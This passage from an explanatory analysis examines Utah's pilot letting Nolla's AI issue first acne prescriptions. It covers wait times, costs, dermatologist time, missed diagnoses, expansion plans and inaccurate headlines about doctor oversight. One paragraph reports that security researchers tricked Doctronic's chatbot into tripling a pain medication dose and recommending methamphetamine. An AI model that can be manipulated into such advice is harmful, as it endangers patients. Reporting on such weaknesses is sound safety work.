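The first figure closely matches a 2025 survey by AMN Healthcare, a medical staffing firm. Callers tried to book appointments as new patients in 15 large metropolitan areas, and the average wait was 36.5 days for a dermatologist and 23.5 days for a family doctor.

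Neither number is a good estimate for acne patients in Utah. The survey included no Utah cities, and its callers asked for a skin cancer check, not acne treatment. Rural Utahns may wait longer than people in Salt Lake City, since dermatologists mostly work in cities, and a statewide average would hide that difference. The Office could cheaply get a better estimate by having someone call Utah clinics and ask for an acne appointment.

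For anyone who would otherwise use ordinary telehealth, the AI saves part of a day rather than five weeks.

The Ground News summary put the price of a typical visit at $150 to $300. A year of Nolla's app costs $59.88, not counting the cream. Someone without insurance who would otherwise pay for two or three visits would save a lot, but an insured patient may owe only a small fee per visit.

### Would dermatologists spend the time on melanoma?

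Fadul asked KSL's readers whether they would rather have dermatologists treat "basic acne cases" or melanoma, the deadliest common skin cancer. The argument is especially strong in Utah, which has the country's highest melanoma rate.

The pilot is too small to free much of dermatologists' time. If it treats 600 people who would each otherwise have had a 15-minute appointment with a dermatologist, it would free 150 hours, about a month of one doctor's work. The real figure is probably lower, because many of these patients would have gone to a family doctor or a drugstore instead. A statewide service could free much more time.

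Cancer patients also might not get the freed appointments. In a 2007 study, Jack Resneck and colleagues had callers request appointments with dermatologists in 12 American cities. The median wait was 26 days for a patient with a changing mole and 8 days for one who wanted Botox. Dermatologists could apparently see people quickly when they wanted to, and cosmetic work pays well. Fadul's argument depends on clinics reserving the freed appointments for people with suspicious moles, which neither Nolla nor the state can make them do.

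### What patients might lose

Critics of AI prescribing worry most about missed diagnoses. Supporters can fairly answer that clinicians also miss things in photographs, and that a patient who waits five weeks has no diagnosis in the meantime.

But a dermatologist who sees a 30-year-old about acne in the office may also notice a strange mole on the patient's neck. Neither kind of remote service offers the same chance. Nolla's app is less likely to catch such a mole because it photographs the face and the pilot covers only acne. Utah has a lot of melanoma, so the app could at least remind patients that a face scan for acne is not a skin cancer check.

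The worry about weaker ties to a doctor also began with refills. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) listed erosion of the patient-physician relationship among the concerns about Doctronic. This concern is serious for someone with diabetes, whose doctor uses each renewal to ask about other problems, but less so for an otherwise healthy adult with acne, who might see a dermatologist only twice. Many of Nolla's patients may have no such relationship, since roughly one in five adults in Utah has no regular doctor.

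Another popular argument against Utah's pilots, that users can trick the AI, applies less well to Nolla. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) describes how security researchers tricked Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine as a treatment. The article notes that the state's refill service has some separate safeguards. Nolla's fixed form leaves little room for such tricks. Users could still lie on it, but they would only get acne cream.

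### Whether acne is the first step

Bressman wrote in April that the refill pilot "may seem a modest step", and warned that similar pilots would follow. That warning proved correct when Utah went from AI renewals to AI first prescriptions in nine months, before it had seen how the renewals worked without a doctor's prior approval. Doctronic's founders had told Fortune in January that they hoped to expand into new prescriptions for low-risk conditions.

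Fadul is equally open about his hopes. "If the data proves out", he would like to treat patients from the age of 13, and he sees promise in radiology, urinary tract infections and influenza. These are very different proposals:

- Teenagers would be the smallest change, since they use the same creams. But the pilot treats only adults, so its results will not show how well the software handles younger faces or parental consent.
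- Influenza would require pills, which the pilot forbids. However, antiviral drugs work best within 48 hours of the first symptoms, so a fast prescription has a clearer medical benefit than it does for acne. A positive flu test is also firmer evidence than a selfie.
- Urinary infections, which Boyd has also mentioned, likewise have a test but usually need oral antibiotics.
- Radiology is a separate business. Reading a scan does not involve writing a prescription, and an acne pilot provides almost no evidence about it.

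The state responds to fears of a slippery slope by saying that Nolla cannot expand to other conditions without the Office's signature. This is a real barrier only if the Office demands new evidence for each condition, rather than treating a good record with creams as proof that Nolla can be trusted in general. Doctors and patients can ask for the stricter approach when they comment on the Office's draft law on clinical AI. Nonalgorithmic reports that the Office has invited feedback on the draft, which it did not do publicly for Nolla's agreement.

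### Headlines about missing doctors

Several headlines suggested that the pilot did not involve doctors. Sunil's said Utah was allowing acne prescriptions "without a doctor". TechSpot's used the phrase "without direct human oversight", and the article's first paragraph called Utah the first state "to replace a doctor with an AI". Both articles later described how doctors would review the prescriptions. In France, *Prescriptions médicales par intelligence artificielle* (Yophy, 2026) used "sans médecin" (without a doctor) in its headline, but its summary explained that the program does not do away with doctors.

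KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) wrongly told readers that doctors "must still review every case". Stevens was also too reassuring in describing the pilot as a test of whether technology can expand access "without replacing human medical judgement", because from the second stage on, the software's decisions take effect before any review by a doctor.

Vohnoutka (2026), in *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State*, chose a better phrase. A patient can skip the visit even while two physicians check the file. The accuracy of each wording depends on the stage:

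| Wording | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Without a doctor" (Sunil) | False | True until the later review | True for most prescriptions |
| "Without direct human oversight" (TechSpot) | False | True only when the AI prescribes | Mostly true, apart from audits and reported problems |
| "Doctors must still review every case" (KLIF) | True | True, but afterwards | False |
| "Without a doctor's visit" (Vohnoutka) | True | True | True |

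Vohnoutka's subheading, published on 4 November, was less careful, saying that Utah lets the app send prescriptions "straight to pharmacies". ABC News had reported Nolla's statement that the first stage would last at least four weeks, so the app could not have started doing this before 2 November, and nobody had announced that it had.

ABC News also reported conditions that the state's FAQ leaves out. According to Nolla, the second stage lasts at least eight weeks, and each move to a new stage requires zero serious adverse events and written approval from the state. If these terms are in the proposal, they are binding. They would prevent Nolla from getting through its first 100 patients in a few days and from starting the third stage before 28 December 2026. Four weeks is long enough to see skin irritation, but not to learn whether the acne has cleared.

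On the size of the second stage, TechSpot's figure of "the next 400" patients conflicts with Fadul's of about 500 more.

### A Utah company with Utah's approval

The mistake about Nolla's home state spread when Mid-Utah Radio reprinted the ABC News text. ROCK 106.7's *'AI-Powered Prescriptions' Pilot Program Announced By Medical Company* (2026) placed the company in Utah in its first sentence and in New York City in its second. The error is small, but it could give the false impression that Utah bent its rules for a local business.

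ROCK 106.7 also changed ABC's "state authorization" to "approval". "Authorization" is more accurate, because the agreement disclaims any state approval of Nolla's use of AI. Bruce at least applied "approval" to the pilot in the headline and mentioned physician oversight in the summary.

### What Nolla was first to do

Nolla claims that its pilot is the first in the United States in which a state regulator has authorized AI to issue initial prescriptions. Doctronic's Utah program, which launched nine months earlier, used AI only for renewals, but headlines about that launch did not make the distinction. Gizmodo's was *Utah Becomes First State to Let AI Prescribe Medication*. Axios used "nation's first AI drug prescriptions", though its article explained that a human doctor still had to issue the first one. The Utah Department of Commerce limited its own claim to renewals.

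AI had already prepared prescriptions for clinicians to review and diagnosed an eye disease without a specialist. The pilot is new in that an American state has agreed to let software diagnose a new patient, choose a drug and send the order to a pharmacy, all before any physician has looked at the case.

As far as anyone had announced by 5 December, Nolla was first only in receiving permission, because physicians were still approving its prescriptions. Physicians were also still approving Doctronic's renewals long after Fortune wrote in January that AI was prescribing in Utah with "no doctor required".

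### Similar cases abroad

The post on Free Republic called Nolla's the "World's First" autonomous acne prescriptions, a bigger claim than the company's own. The closest foreign precedent is probably a trial at a clinic in Saudi Arabia, which the Shanghai company Synyi AI and the Saudi hospital group Almoosa Health began in April 2025. An AI questioned patients about respiratory complaints, made a diagnosis and proposed a treatment, including drugs, and a human doctor had to sign the plan. The trial closely resembles Nolla's first stage, but it began a year and a half earlier and covered conditions that can be more dangerous than acne.

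In Europe, software already makes some decisions about patients' skin without a clinician. DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, examines magnified photographs of suspicious spots for signs of cancer. In 2025 it received European certification to do this on its own, so it can clear a patient whose spot looks harmless. A mistake could be fatal, so the decision is more serious than choosing an acne cream, but DERM does not prescribe anything.

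Neither case matches what Utah has authorized for Nolla's second stage. An online clinic abroad may have done the same thing with less publicity, so "first in the United States" is a much safer claim than "first in the world".
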